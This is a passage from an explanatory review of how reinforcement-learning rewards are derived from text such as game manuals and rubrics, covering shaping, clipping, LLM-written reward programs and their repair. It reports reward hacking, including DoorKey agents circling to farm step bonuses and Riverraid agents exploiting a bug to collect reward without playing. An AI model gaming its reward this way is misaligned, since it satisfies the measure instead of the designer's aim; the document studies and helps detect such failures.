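
Φ(s) = Σ w(e) × n(e).

If each gate in Skiing is worth 5, a skier who has passed three gates has a potential of 15. Passing the fourth gate adds a bonus of 0.99 × 20 − 15 = 4.8. While the potential is 15, each step without a new gate subtracts 0.15, and the end of the run subtracts the full potential. The skier starts with a potential of 0, so the discounted total of the bonuses is also 0. If a language model wrongly labeled hitting trees as good, the total would still be 0 and the best policy would not change.

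This protection also limits what the manual can contribute, because a potential can help an agent pursue the environment reward but can't add to the objective. Without an environment reward, every policy from the same starting state would earn the same total. Therefore, a system like OCALM, whose generated program replaces the game score completely, can't use this repair.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes a similar repair for a language model that scores an agent's progress towards a subgoal from 0 to 1. The score is used as the potential, so a wrong score may slow learning but shouldn't change which policy is best. In a three-state test problem, the best policy stayed the same even with misleading potentials up to 20 times the size of the task's reward. Hounwanou and colleagues have not yet tested whether the scores speed up learning.

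The guarantee is easy to break in practice. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that every state that ends an episode must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent may gain from ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

Each step must also subtract the same potential that the previous step added. Hounwanou and colleagues' algorithm does not do this when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent completes "fetch the key" with a score of 1, and the next subgoal, "open the door", scores 0 in the same state. The algorithm adds the 1 and then subtracts 0, so the agent keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal. Their three-state test could not reveal the problem because it used no subgoals. The potentials would cancel again if the algorithm added the new subgoal's score instead of the old one's when the subgoal changes.

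### How clipping erases differences in importance

Many Atari-playing programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so that one set of training settings works for games with very different scores. Wu and colleagues therefore expected bonuses from 2 to 50 to have similar effects, but they published no test of this.

Clipping can erase a manual's information about amounts. Suppose a manual leads the system to assign 2 for eating a fruit and −50 for losing a life. Eating two fruits at the cost of a life should total 2 + 2 − 50 = −46. After clipping, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the agent learns that the trade is worthwhile. The designer can avoid this by dividing all amounts by 50 before clipping, which gives 0.04 for a fruit and −1 for a life.

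Clipping also breaks potential-based shaping, because the bonuses cancel only if their amounts are exact. In the three-step example, clipping changes the rewards from 0.97, 1.95 and −5 to 0.97, 1 and −1. The discounted total becomes 0.98 instead of −2, and it now depends on the route the agent takes. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says that reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training, also preserves the guarantee only under certain conditions.

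### How generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied what goes wrong when a language model writes reward programs without the potential-based form. Their main tests used nine MiniGrid tasks. In one, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the task itself gives a reward only at the goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a description of each task and wrote a Python reward program that could look up details such as the agent's position and what it was carrying. The researchers then trained agents with PPO for 3,000 episodes, with ten random seeds per condition.

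Two kinds of failure recurred. Wang and colleagues call the first reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One program for the eight-by-eight version of DoorKey gave a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished only about 5 per cent of its episodes. If an agent takes three steps forward for every turn, it collects an average of 0.015 per step, which is worth about 1.5 at γ = 0.99 if it continues indefinitely. That is more than the reward for reaching the goal, and reaching the goal ends the bonuses.

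The other common failure was misreading the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but some programs treated the numbers as compass directions. Others looked up information that the game did not provide. These mistakes disappeared when the prompt fully documented the interface. Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent, a fault found in a few programs.

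### Repairing the programs

To repair a program, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on it for a trial run of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeded in fewer than 95 per cent of them, they returned the program to Haiku with the success rate, the average reward and a warning about the likely fault, and Haiku wrote a new version. They repeated this for up to three rounds.

In one DoorKey run, the first program gave the agent a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step it held the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore gave as much reward as opening the door, and the agent succeeded in 29 per cent of the trial episodes. Haiku removed the reward for holding the key and rewarded progress across the grid instead, which raised success to 67 per cent. After another revision, it reached 78 per cent. The final version dropped the continuing progress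 bonuses, gave 0.3 for opening the door and penalised the agent for staying still for more than 60 steps. In full training, the agent succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes.

The table gives average success over the last 100 training episodes for all nine tasks. "One-shot" means that Haiku wrote the program once, without a trial run.

| Task | No added reward | One-shot | Repaired | Written by a person |
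|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
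| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Agents trained with repaired programs did very well on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where they rarely succeeded without a bonus. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did worse on average with generated rewards than without them, even after repair. Agents could already learn something from the task's own reward on these two, so a poor bonus could do more harm. Performance on the hardest tasks stayed near zero under every condition.

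The one-shot average for DoorKey-8×8 combines programs that worked almost perfectly with others that hardly worked at all. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of these programs, using five random seeds for each. The choice of program accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 100 per cent. Training another agent on a bad program was therefore unlikely to produce a much better result.

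### What made the repairs work

The repaired programs had several advantages over the one-shot programs, including more training episodes and a better prompt. Training one-shot agents for as many episodes as the repair process used left them at 57.9 per cent on DoorKey-8×8, so extra practice did not explain the gain. The wording of the prompt explained much more:

| What Haiku received when revising | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
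|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about the current program | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the gain came from the general list of failures, which requires no trial run. The warnings about the particular program may have helped further, but with ten seeds the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

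Wang and colleagues then gave the one-shot writer the same full interface description and failure advice as the repair process, and also tried two stronger models. Each pair of agents started from the same program.

| Model | Task | One-shot with full advice | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
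| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Repair raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. A good prompt and a strong model may leave little to repair.

Choosing among several programs also worked well. With Haiku, the experimenters tried a method that wrote two candidates, revised the better one twice without a diagnosis, and kept the best result. It used as many model calls and training episodes as the repair process allowed. It averaged 98.4 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor. Both scores are somewhat higher than those of the repaired programs in the table above, but again the differences could be due to chance. This method is a small version of Eureka's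 search and needs the same measure of success.

More text did not always help either. The programs could read short descriptions of events, such as the agent opening a door. When Wang and colleagues removed these descriptions, the average success rate on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2 to 86.8 per cent over five seeds. Programs written with the descriptions tended to contain overly specific rules, while those written without them relied more on the agent's position and what it was carrying.

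### Retuning the weights in a racing game

Sometimes the reward covers the right events but gives them the wrong importance. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, had a language model adjust only the weights in

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K.

Each f measures one aspect of play, and the model chooses the weights w. The racing game had measures for speed, leaving the road, side-to-side position on the road, and staying close to a set path. The goal was to finish laps as fast as possible without leaving the track.

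OpenAI's o3 model proposed the first weights from a description of the game and the goal. After each round of training, it received all the earlier weights and a summary of the results, such as how often the car left the road, and proposed new weights. A human expert did the same job with the same written summaries. Neither could watch the car.

| Round | Laps completed with o3's weights | Laps completed with the expert's weights |
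|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

One round of feedback helped o3 far more than the description alone had. The expert's weights eventually did better, but one more change made them much worse, so keeping the best version is safer than keeping the latest. The comparison involves one expert and one sequence of weights from each side, too little to show that o3 is generally steadier.

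This method suits rewards from manuals, because a manual often makes clear that crashing is bad without stating how many seconds gained by speed would offset a crash. Results from training can supply that information. But the method can't add a missing measure, and clipping could undo its changes to the weights. For example, raising an event's weight from 5 to 10 has no effect if the program clips each event's reward to 1.

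### Checks a designer can run

Some faults show up before any training. For each bonus b, the designer can estimate the smallest number of steps L in which an agent could earn it again, and compare

b / (1 − γᴸ)

with the discounted value of finishing the task. If the first number is larger, the agent may do better by repeating the event. The designer can then pay the bonus only once or turn it into a potential. A one-time bonus can still tempt the agent into a detour, but the agent can't collect it indefinitely.

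During training, the designer should record the true measure of the task separately from the agent's reward. In an Atari game, the designer would plot the game score and the text-derived reward as two lines. A single line for their sum would make the circling DoorKey agent appear to improve as it collected more bonuses. Separate records also work when reward is delayed, since they need only the score at the end of each episode. When no program can measure success, a person can judge a sample of episodes.

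A short trial run can then reveal a bad reward before a long run wastes time on it. Wang and colleagues flagged reward flooding when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 per cent. These thresholds depend on the size of the rewards and need adjusting for each task. A promising agent may also trigger the warning if it has learned to fetch the key and open the door but not yet to reach the goal. When the experimenters switched this warning off, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 per cent in a test with three seeds.

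The length of the trial also matters. On KeyCorridor, trials of 300, 500 and 800 episodes led to final success rates of 49, 40 and 100 per cent, again with three seeds each. A poor result may come from the program or from chance, so it is worth trying several programs and more than one seed.

The warning fails if the task has no yes-or-no measure of success. Wang and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, whose score depends on how well it moves. Their system recorded every episode as a failure, so the warning appeared in every round and Haiku kept removing useful parts of the reward. The resulting agents scored 525, compared with 882 for agents trained for the same number of episodes on the robot's ordinary reward.

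A designer can also look for a change in how the two records are related. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduces six detectors for use during training. One raises an alarm when the correlation between the training reward and the true objective falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the detectors together found 81.7 per cent of the reward hacking, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct.

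These checks work only if the agent can't game the measure of success. The NetHack agents that hallucinated the oracle would have passed them, but anyone watching a few of their successful episodes would have noticed the hallucination.

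## Which parts of an objective can be put into words?

The repairs in the last section all needed a separate measure of success, such as laps completed or goals reached. Without one, the manual is the only definition of success, and some parts of an objective are much easier to put into words than others. Skiing is a good test case because its scoring rule is short and exact. For each part of the player's aim, we can ask whether the manual states or only implies it, whether a program can measure it, and whether a reward can express it.

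### Skiing's manual and its scoring rule

In the emulated game, the Farama Foundation explains, "Seconds are your only rewards", and each missed gate adds five of them. If T is the time in seconds to reach the bottom and m is the number of missed gates, then

score = −100 × (T + 5m).

A skier who finishes a clean run in 45 seconds scores −4,500, which is worse than the −4,300 for a 38-second run with one missed gate. The formula has no separate penalty for hitting a tree. The skier gets up and keeps going, so a crash lowers the score only through the time lost.

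Read and Reward, by Wu and colleagues, worked from a different rule. Its two published answers about aim and scoring mention time but not gates. They fit the downhill races on the original cartridge, which also offered slalom races with gates. The emulator offers only one mode, which has gates, and the Farama Foundation refers readers to the manual's section on slalom racing for the gate penalty. RoBERTa therefore probably copied accurate sentences from the wrong part of the manual.

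Even a simple description of a goal can be ambiguous. The Farama Foundation describes the goal of the Atari game Skiing as running through all the gates in the fastest time. Taken literally, a run that misses a gate has failed, so a clean run of 45 seconds beats any faster run that misses one. Only the scoring rule, which adds five seconds for each missed gate, shows that a run with one miss ranks above the clean run if it finishes in under 40 seconds.

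| Part of the objective | In the text? | Can a program measure it? | As a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the bottom | Stated | Yes, the run ends there | A bonus at the end, or a cost that stops there |
| Be fast | Stated | Yes, by counting steps | A small cost per step |
| Pass the gates | Stated in the slalom rules | Only if it can detect a pass or a miss | A penalty for each miss |
| Avoid trees | Implied by the time a crash takes | Yes, through the clock | Nothing extra, since time covers it |
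| Trade seconds against gates | Stated as five seconds a gate | Only if it measures both | The ratio of the two penalties |

Gate passes may be easier to measure than the manual suggests. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* notes that the top of the screen shows how many gates the skier has not passed. A program could detect a successful pass by checking when this number drops by one, without finding or pairing any flags.

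### What words carry well and badly

Goals, prohibitions and events are easy to put into words. "Reach the bottom" identifies a final state, and "avoid trees" identifies an object and implies a negative reward for hitting it. Read and Reward stores little more than this kind of information, which was enough to improve the agent's play.

Amounts are harder to put into words. If a crash takes two seconds, the skier loses 200 points under the scoring rule, compared with 500 for a missed gate, and so should accept two crashes to save one gate. Rewards of 5 for a gate and −5 for a tree reverse that advice, because two crashes then outweigh one gate. If the program adds the 5 to the game's raw points, the bonus is also too small, since it equals a twentieth of a second, a hundredth of the gate's true value. Skiing's rules are unusual because they include an exchange rate between mistakes and time.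 An instruction to tidy a room quickly without breaking anything doesn't specify how many minutes a broken cup is worth.

Manuals also omit thresholds. According to a review in Creative Computing Video & Arcade Games (1983), each Skiing run has its own time to beat, but the instruction booklet doesn't list these times. The review gives 28.2 seconds for Game 3. A player who wants to beat that time has a different objective from one who wants a low average. Suppose one skier always takes 29 seconds, while another takes 27 seconds half the time and 35 the other half. The first has the better average, 29 seconds against 31, but only the second ever beats 28.2 seconds.

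Timing and motor skill can hardly be put into words. The Skiing manual advises players to learn to control the tips of their skis, but a player also has to know how early to turn before a tree. This gap matters less for a reward than for a plan, because the agent can learn the timing through practice. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *GRACE* that a reward is often far simpler to express than the behaviour that maximises it.

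Manuals also omit what their writers take for granted. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river, for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued, so they collected the reward without flying anywhere. No manual would forbid this, because its writer assumes that the player wants to play.

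### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three kinds. The first is misweighting, where the reward covers the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance, such as by assigning the same reward to a gate and a tree.

An ontological error uses the wrong concept to stand for the right one. In Skiing, the manual's slalom rules concern passing between two flags, while Read and Reward rewards touching a flag. The reward for horizontal distance to the flags, which led the skier to stop between them, had the same kind of fault. Pan and colleagues also use this label for a reward that leaves out a concern entirely. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the tool for altering Atari games, gives a sample reward for Skiing of 100 for each gate passed and 0 otherwise. This reward leaves out time, so a clean run of 90 seconds receives the same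 total as one of 45, ignoring discounting.

A scope error means measuring the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. In the Skiing manual, elapsed time covers the whole run. If a program starts its clock at the first gate, the skier can wait at the top of the hill without penalty.

To see what such faults do, Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured how they scored on the true one. In one traffic test, the true aim included short journeys, but the flawed reward increased with average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road so that the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey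 time because the stopped car never finished its journey.

| Kind of error | Rewards tested | Rewards that lowered true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concepts | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 |

These counts suggest that substituting a concept is more dangerous than getting a weight wrong, but nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a rule. Wrong weights can also take longer to do damage. One Riverraid reward underweighted smooth movement. The table counts it as harmless because larger networks did not do worse, but when the experimenters trained an agent on it for longer, true performance rose and then fell.

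In most of the nine cases, the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated. That weakens the evidence from Wu and colleagues' correlation between text-derived reward and game score, because a strong correlation early in training may not last.

### Tasks that no simple reward can express

Every fault described so far could be fixed by a better reward. But Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express some tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on how the agent reached the current state.

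Suppose a skier on a short run comes to two trees, one after the other, with the instruction "pass both trees on the same side". The skier chooses left or right at each tree, and the run ends after the second. Going left both times or right both times is acceptable, but the state at the second tree does not record which way the skier went at the first.

Let x(L) and x(R) be the rewards for going left and right at the first tree, and y(L) and y(R) the rewards at the second. The four policies have these returns:

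V(LL) = x(L) + γy(L)
V(RR) = x(R) + γy(R)
V(LR) = x(L) + γy(R)
V(RL) = x(R) + γy(L).

The first two add up to x(L) + x(R) + γy(L) + γy(R), and so do the last two. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first total would have to be larger, so no choice of the four rewards can produce that ranking. A reward of 1 for every left turn, for instance, makes LL the best policy but RR the worst.

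Abel and colleagues give an example in which the agent must take a different action in each state. They also give a more natural case, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies, one for each direction, better than all the others.

To find out how often a task has no suitable reward, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of these tasks rose when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment and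 a list of acceptable policies, neither of which a manual supplies.

They also show that one task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. If a manual gives one set of instructions for several courses, the designer could therefore need a different reward for each course.

These proofs show that exceptions exist, but they don't establish exactly which tasks are affected, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out. The paper studies three broad classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, an instruction never to enter a part of the slope from which the next gate is out of reach would be modal.

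### Adding memory

The two-tree proof depends on the state at the second tree having no record of the choice at the first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes Abel and colleagues' restrictions as limits on rewards that use the same states as the environment. If the program stores the first choice, it can give a reward of 1 at the second tree when the two choices match and 0 otherwise. LL and RR then have a return of γ, and LR and RL have a return of 0.

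A reward machine is an organised way to add such memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of internal states, with rules for moving between them when named events occur and for what to pay in each. Their example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

1. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet". Reaching the office pays nothing.
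2. When the robot gets the coffee, the machine moves to a state that means "has coffee".
3. Reaching the office in that state pays 1 and ends the task.
4. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task without payment.

The same location therefore earns a different reward depending on what happened earlier. The agent has to observe both its surroundings and the machine's internal state to tell whether to head for the coffee or the office.

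Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, including many that researchers write in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "never touch a tree before the first gate". But a reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, so it can't count without an upper bound. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting visits to a state.

Skiing stays within this limit. With 20 gates, a machine needs only 21 internal states to track how many the skier has missed, and it can add five seconds for each one at the bottom. The number at the top of the game's screen also makes this history visible in the current image. Similarly, the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man turn blue to show that she has recently eaten an energy pill. The designer can also avoid counting by adding the five seconds as soon as the skier misses a gate.

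Language models can now write these machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) turns a task description into a reward machine that gives the agent reward for subgoals such as collecting keys and opening doors. Each state of the machine also has a text description, which the agent's policy receives as input, so skills learned in one task can carry over to another with similar descriptions.

Someone still has to supply the events. According to *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), ARM-FM uses the environment's source code for this. *RM-VLM* instead uses a vision-language model to detect events in images. Because the model makes mistakes, the system keeps a probability for each internal state of the machine. The order of events in the text then helps to correct false detections.

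Suppose a robot must unlock a drawer before opening it. The detector reports "drawer open" in 90 per cent of cases when the drawer is open and 5 per cent when it is closed. Once the drawer is unlocked, it has a 10 per cent chance of opening at each step. If the system is 95 per cent sure that the robot has unlocked the drawer, a report that it is open is correct with a probability of

(0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.905 × 0.05) ≈ 65 per cent.

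If the system is only 2 per cent sure that the drawer is unlocked, the same report has about a 3 per cent chance of being correct. The reward is the change in the expected total payment, so the agent receives very little for the unlikely report.

Agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained with other rewards from vision-language models in three sets of tasks, which covered grid navigation, robot manipulation and collecting objects in three dimensions. However, the system needs the detector's error rates, which Parac and Ardon estimate by comparing its output with correct labels on sample recordings.

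### Can a reader fill the gaps?

People often follow incomplete instructions successfully. They can tidy a room sensibly, for example, without being told how much a broken cup matters. Language is therefore arguably enough to specify an objective, if the reader infers what the writer meant instead of applying each sentence literally.

Two lines of research have turned this argument into working models. In 2022, Jessy Lin and colleagues studied requests such as asking for a particular airline's flight. A literal listener only books that flight, while a better one also learns something about the customer's general preferences that it can use when the options change. In the same year, Theodore Sumers and colleagues compared instructions, which tell a listener what to do, with descriptions, which tell a listener what is valuable. Instructions worked better when the listener had little freedom,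 and descriptions worked better when it would have to act independently. For example, telling a skier to turn left at a certain point is useful only on that slope, but telling them that hitting a tree will slow them down is useful on every slope.

A reader can even learn from what a manual leaves out. Suppose it is equally likely, before reading, that hitting a tree carries a separate penalty or that it doesn't. A writer who sets out the scoring would mention such a penalty 90 per cent of the time. If the manual lists a penalty for missed gates but none for trees, the probability that trees carry no penalty rises to

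0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91 per cent.

This inference depends on knowing what the writer would have thought worth mentioning. If the penalty seemed so obvious that only one writer in ten would state it, its absence from the manual raises the probability that there is no penalty only to 53 per cent. An omission can mean that something doesn't matter or, as with the frozen plane in Riverraid, that it seemed too obvious to state. A reader who confuses the two will get the objective wrong.

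A reader also can't infer arbitrary choices from context. The five-second penalty for a missed gate could have been three seconds or ten, and the time to beat on Game 3 could have been 30 seconds. A careful reader might guess the right order of magnitude, but would need the manual, the designer or the game to find the exact figure.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

If words and numbers are both incomplete, an agent can treat the reward it receives as a clue to the real aim. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. It starts from Bayes' rule:

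P(aim | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | aim) × P(aim).

The middle term is based on the assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The stated reward is therefore strong evidence of what they want in those situations, but weak evidence of what they want in others.

Suppose someone adds patches of ice to the Skiing course. The manual doesn't mention ice, so a system that reads it literally gives a reward of 0 for touching it. Under inverse reward design, the omission is only weak evidence of how the writer would value ice, because the writer was describing a course without any. If values of −5, 0 and 5 are all plausible, an agent that plans for the worst case will go around the ice whenever the detour reduces its reward by less than 5. But the same caution also makes the agent avoid things that turn out to be harmless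 or good.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply a similar idea without modelling the designer. They assume only that the stated reward has a known correlation r with the true one when an existing reference policy is in control. The agent then looks for the policy that does best under the worst true reward that fits this assumption. If g is the new policy's gain in stated reward over the reference policy, and D measures how far the situations it visits differ from the reference policy's, then

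true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²),

with both gains measured in standard deviations.

With r = 0.8, g = 1 and D = 2, the true gain is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the agent earns the same stated reward by behaving much less like the reference policy, so that D = 5, the lower bound falls to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the new policy might be worse than the old one. Among ordinary skiers, those who touch more flags may well have better scores, but a skier who circles a single flag is outside the range of behaviour where that correlation holds.

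In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that keeps the agent close to a reference policy. But a manual contains neither a reference policy nor a value for r. A designer would have to get them from recorded play and a judgement of how good that play was.

### What demonstrations and comparisons add

Recorded play can also reveal the objective directly. Suppose an expert skier makes a two-second detour to pass one gate but skips another that would have taken eight. If the expert knows the rules and is in full control, the penalty for missing a gate must be between two and eight seconds. The recording also shows when to start a turn and that the skier should keep moving, neither of which anyone thought to write down.

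Sapora and colleagues built a system, GRACE, that infers a reward program from such recordings without any description of the task:

1. A language model receives examples of expert play and random play and writes several reward programs in Python.
2. The system scores each program by how well its rewards separate the two kinds of play.
3. The language model sees examples that a program judged badly, together with the rewards it gave them, and writes an improved version. The system keeps the best programs and repeats this step.
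4. An agent trains on the best program. The system adds the agent's play to the non-expert examples, so that the next round of programs can learn from any loopholes it found.

The score in the second step uses the quantity

D = e^r / (e^r + π),

where r is the program's reward for a state and π is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action taken. D estimates how likely the example is to have come from the expert. With π = 0.5, a reward of 1 gives D = 0.84 and a reward of −1 gives D = 0.42. A good program produces high values for expert play and low values for the rest.

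The table gives average returns for four simulated robots. GAIL is an older method that trains a neural network to distinguish expert behavior from the agent's. The GRACE figures are for the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B.

| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL, 10 recordings | GAIL, 200 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 |
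| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 |

Agents trained with GRACE's programs reached 83 to 98 per cent of the returns of agents trained on the true reward. Finding each program took about 2,000 language model calls on average. Unlike GAIL's network, each program is code that a person can read and compare with a manual.

Demonstrations also leave out information about the objective. An expert who misses a gate may have decided it wasn't worth reaching or may have made a mistake, and the recording looks the same either way. An expert who never hits a tree provides no direct evidence of how bad a collision is. GRACE's fourth step treats all of the agent's play as non-expert, so once the agent plays well, some of its good moves count as examples of what to avoid.

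A person, as well as a vision-language model, can compare runs, and these comparisons directly test exchange rates, such as how many seconds a missed gate should add. Suppose a designer knows only that this penalty is between 0 and 16 seconds. The designer shows a person a clean run of 50 seconds and a run of 42 seconds with one missed gate. Someone who applies the game's five-second penalty prefers the second run, because 42 + 5 = 47, so the designer learns that the penalty is less than eight seconds. If the second run instead takes 46 seconds, the person prefers the clean run, which shows that the penalty is more than four seconds. Two more comparisons narrow the value to within one second, provided that the person answers consistently and the runs differ only in time and missed gates.

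## What changes when the agent is itself a language model?

Developers of language models already derive rewards from prose on a large scale. The agent is a language model, and its action is a written answer. In mathematics and programming, a program can often compare the answer with a known solution or run tests on the code. No such program can check whether medical advice is sound or an explanation is clear, so developers write down what a good answer should contain, usually as a list of criteria called a rubric, and a second model grades the answer against that text.

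### From a document to a policy update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a reference answer and derives 7 to 20 criteria from it.
2. The model labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer earns the weight of a pitfall by avoiding it.
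3. The agent writes 16 answers.
4. Another model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the grader accepts the criterion as met and 0 if not.

6. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same question,

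advantage = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / their standard deviation,

and updates the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely.

These steps match the four stages of Read and Reward: reading, judging, detecting and assigning reward. The grader takes the place of the event detector. It has no image to recognise, but it must still decide whether "explains the risks" has happened. Accepting a criterion that the answer does not meet has the same effect as a false detection, and overlooking a good explanation has the same effect as a missed bounding box. There is usually no environment reward to correct either error.

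### An answer that mentions everything

Suppose someone asks whether to repair an old fridge or buy a new one. Answer A is one sentence advising them to consider repair costs, electricity use and recycling. Answer B leaves out recycling, but it compares a £150 repair with a £400 fridge that would save £60 of electricity a year, and shows that the savings would cover the extra cost in just over four years.

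| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the cost of repair | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Mentions electricity use | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Mentions recycling | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 |

Answer B is more useful, but A gets the higher reward. If these were the only two answers in the group, their advantages would be +1 for A and −1 for B. Because of the division by the standard deviation, the small gap in reward produces the same advantages as a large one would.

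The grader is correct here, because the criteria require only mentions. Suppose the first two criteria instead require a comparison of costs and an estimate of the electricity saved. An accurate grader then gives A only 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, while B keeps its 0.85. A lenient grader that accepts a mention as a comparison still gives A the full 1.00. So the same bad result can come from the text or from the grader, and each problem needs a different fix.

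### What rubrics add to a single score

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a grader that gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. Rubrics improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The best version showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for one score instead of using the weighted sum.

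A smaller experiment on HealthBench helps to separate the rubric's contribution from that of the reference answer:

| What the grader used during training | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and a rubric written from a reference answer helped most. HealthBench also grades answers against criteria, so it may favour agents trained on criteria. The gain on multiple-choice questions is smaller but less open to that objection.

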